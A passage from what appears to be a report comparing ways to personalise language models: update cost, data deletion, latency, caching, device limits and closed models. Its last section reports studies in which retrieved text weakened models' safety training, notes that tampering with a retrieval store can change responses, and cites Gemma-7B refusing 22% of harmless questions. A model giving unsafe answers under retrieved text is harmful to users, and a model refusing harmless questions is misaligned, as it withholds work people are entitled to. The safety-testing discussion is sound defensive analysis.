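All of these were multiple-choice questions, so they measured whether a model could identify the right rule, not whether it would follow the rule in conversation. The experiments also didn't include a DPO model. They are good evidence that retrieval can supply detailed rules, but they don't show that retrieval makes a model follow them better than training would.

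The paper describes OPO as easy to update and DPO as hard to update. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it. If the legal rules average 161 tokens, the whole collection contains about 153 million tokens. Embedding them with a 100-million-weight encoder would take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, under 1% of the compute in the earlier estimate for the 14-billion-weight DPO run. Re-embedding a single amended law would take a tiny fraction of that.

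Someone still has to find every entry that a new rule affects. Suppose the software company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. It can replace the policy in seconds, but old support chats that mention the 30-day period may remain in the store, and the search may return one of them. With DPO, outdated preference pairs may likewise remain in the training data, and the company must also retrain the model.

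### Removing one person's data

If a customer asks the company to delete their data, the company can remove their entries from a retrieval system, along with any summaries or cached prompts made from them. A personal adapter is just as simple to delete if it was trained only on that customer's data, as in Salemi and Zamani's design.

Deleting someone's pairs from a pooled dataset doesn't change a DPO model already trained on them. The surest remedy is to retrain the original model without those pairs. At the measured average of 19 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-weight model on UltraFeedback, retraining costs about $38, plus the cost of new tests. One retraining run a month would be affordable, but a separate run for each of 100 requests would cost about $3,800.

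With the personalised DPO that Kirk and colleagues used, the company can delete a user's mixing weights, but the shared vectors and the model have also learned from that user's ratings. Chen and colleagues' summariser has the same limitation for anyone whose data helped to train it.

### Delay and prompt caching

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first word. At the earlier estimate of 0.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, a 14-billion-weight model would take about 1.3 seconds to process 3,175 tokens, the average length of Chen and colleagues' raw pairs for explanations. Their 53-token summaries would take about 0.02 seconds. These times are for one GPU with no other work, and a busy server would add waiting time.

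Adapters can also cause delays. A company can merge a single adapter into the model's weights, but it can't merge thousands of different ones into a shared model, so the server has to load each user's adapter when a query arrives. Salemi and Zamani identify this loading time and retrieval time as obstacles to large-scale use.

Prompt caching saves little computation when the examples change with every query. The vectors that a model stores for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a server can reuse them only up to the first difference between two prompts. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of instructions, followed by 1,000 tokens of examples and a 50-token query. The server can reuse 1,200 of the 1,250 tokens (96%) if the examples are fixed, but only the 200 instruction tokens (16%) if the examples are retrieved for each query.

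If new examples go at the top of a long chat, the server has to process the whole conversation again. Placing them just before the latest message avoids this.

A personal summary suits caching better because it stays the same from one query to the next. Chen and colleagues also tried rewriting the summary for each query, but across eight models this raised the average win rate for explanations from 70.8% to only 72.1%, so the fixed version gave nearly the same benefit. But saved vectors take up far more room than text. At the earlier figure of 0.2 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens, keeping a 1,000-token profile cached for a million users would take 200 terabytes, so it makes more sense to cache a profile only while its owner is chatting.

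### Small devices and closed models

Long prompts are harder to use on a phone or laptop. If a device manages $10^{12}$ operations per second, a 1-billion-weight model would take about six seconds to read 3,175 tokens. Some models also have a low limit on prompt length. Salemi and Zamani limited FlanT5-XXL to 512 tokens for the query and the four retrieved documents combined.

Small models may not understand a long prompt even when it fits. Chen and colleagues gave the same preference pairs and summaries to models that they hadn't trained. These are win rates for explanations against each model without personalisation:

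| Model | All pairs in the prompt | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 27.2% | 62.7% |
| Llama, 11 billion weights | 56.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4% | 70.9% |

Each figure comes from 200 questions, so gaps of a few points may be noise. The result for the smallest model is clear, though. A company that wants to run a model on a phone would do better with DPO or a very short prompt than with several thousand tokens of examples.

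Two of the models in the table, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are closed, as is the GPT-4 model that improved with retrieved laws. Methods that only change the prompt work on these models because they don't need access to the weights. The summariser needs training, but a company can train it on an open model and use its summaries with a closed one.

OPAD and ICDPO both need token probabilities, so they often can't run on closed models. A company can use DPO on a closed model only if the provider offers it as a service, and would normally depend on that provider to run the tuned model.

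### Refusals after retrieval

Changing the prompt can weaken the effect of safety training even though the weights stay the same. In An and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B became less safe with retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs in its prompt. It gave unsafe responses in all 16 risk categories, compared with seven without retrieval.

Removing harmful text from the store wouldn't have prevented most of the unsafe responses. Only 5.3% of searches returned a paragraph with a harmful answer, and 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came after searches that returned none. A single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it less safe.

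Retrieval reduced the safety of some models much less than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe responses was 0.3% without retrieval and 0.7% with safe retrieved text, while GPT-4o's rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Gemma-7B also seemed to be less affected, but mainly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions that came with retrieved text.

The models that were safest without retrieval were mostly also the safest with it, so good safety training still helps. But a safety test on the model alone can miss the problem, so a company should repeat the test with its real store and prompt. It should do this even when the store holds preference examples, since ordinary retrieval lowered refusals for two of Halloran's models, while RAG-Pref raised them. The company also has to control who can edit the store, because tampering with it can change the model's responses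 without changing the weights.
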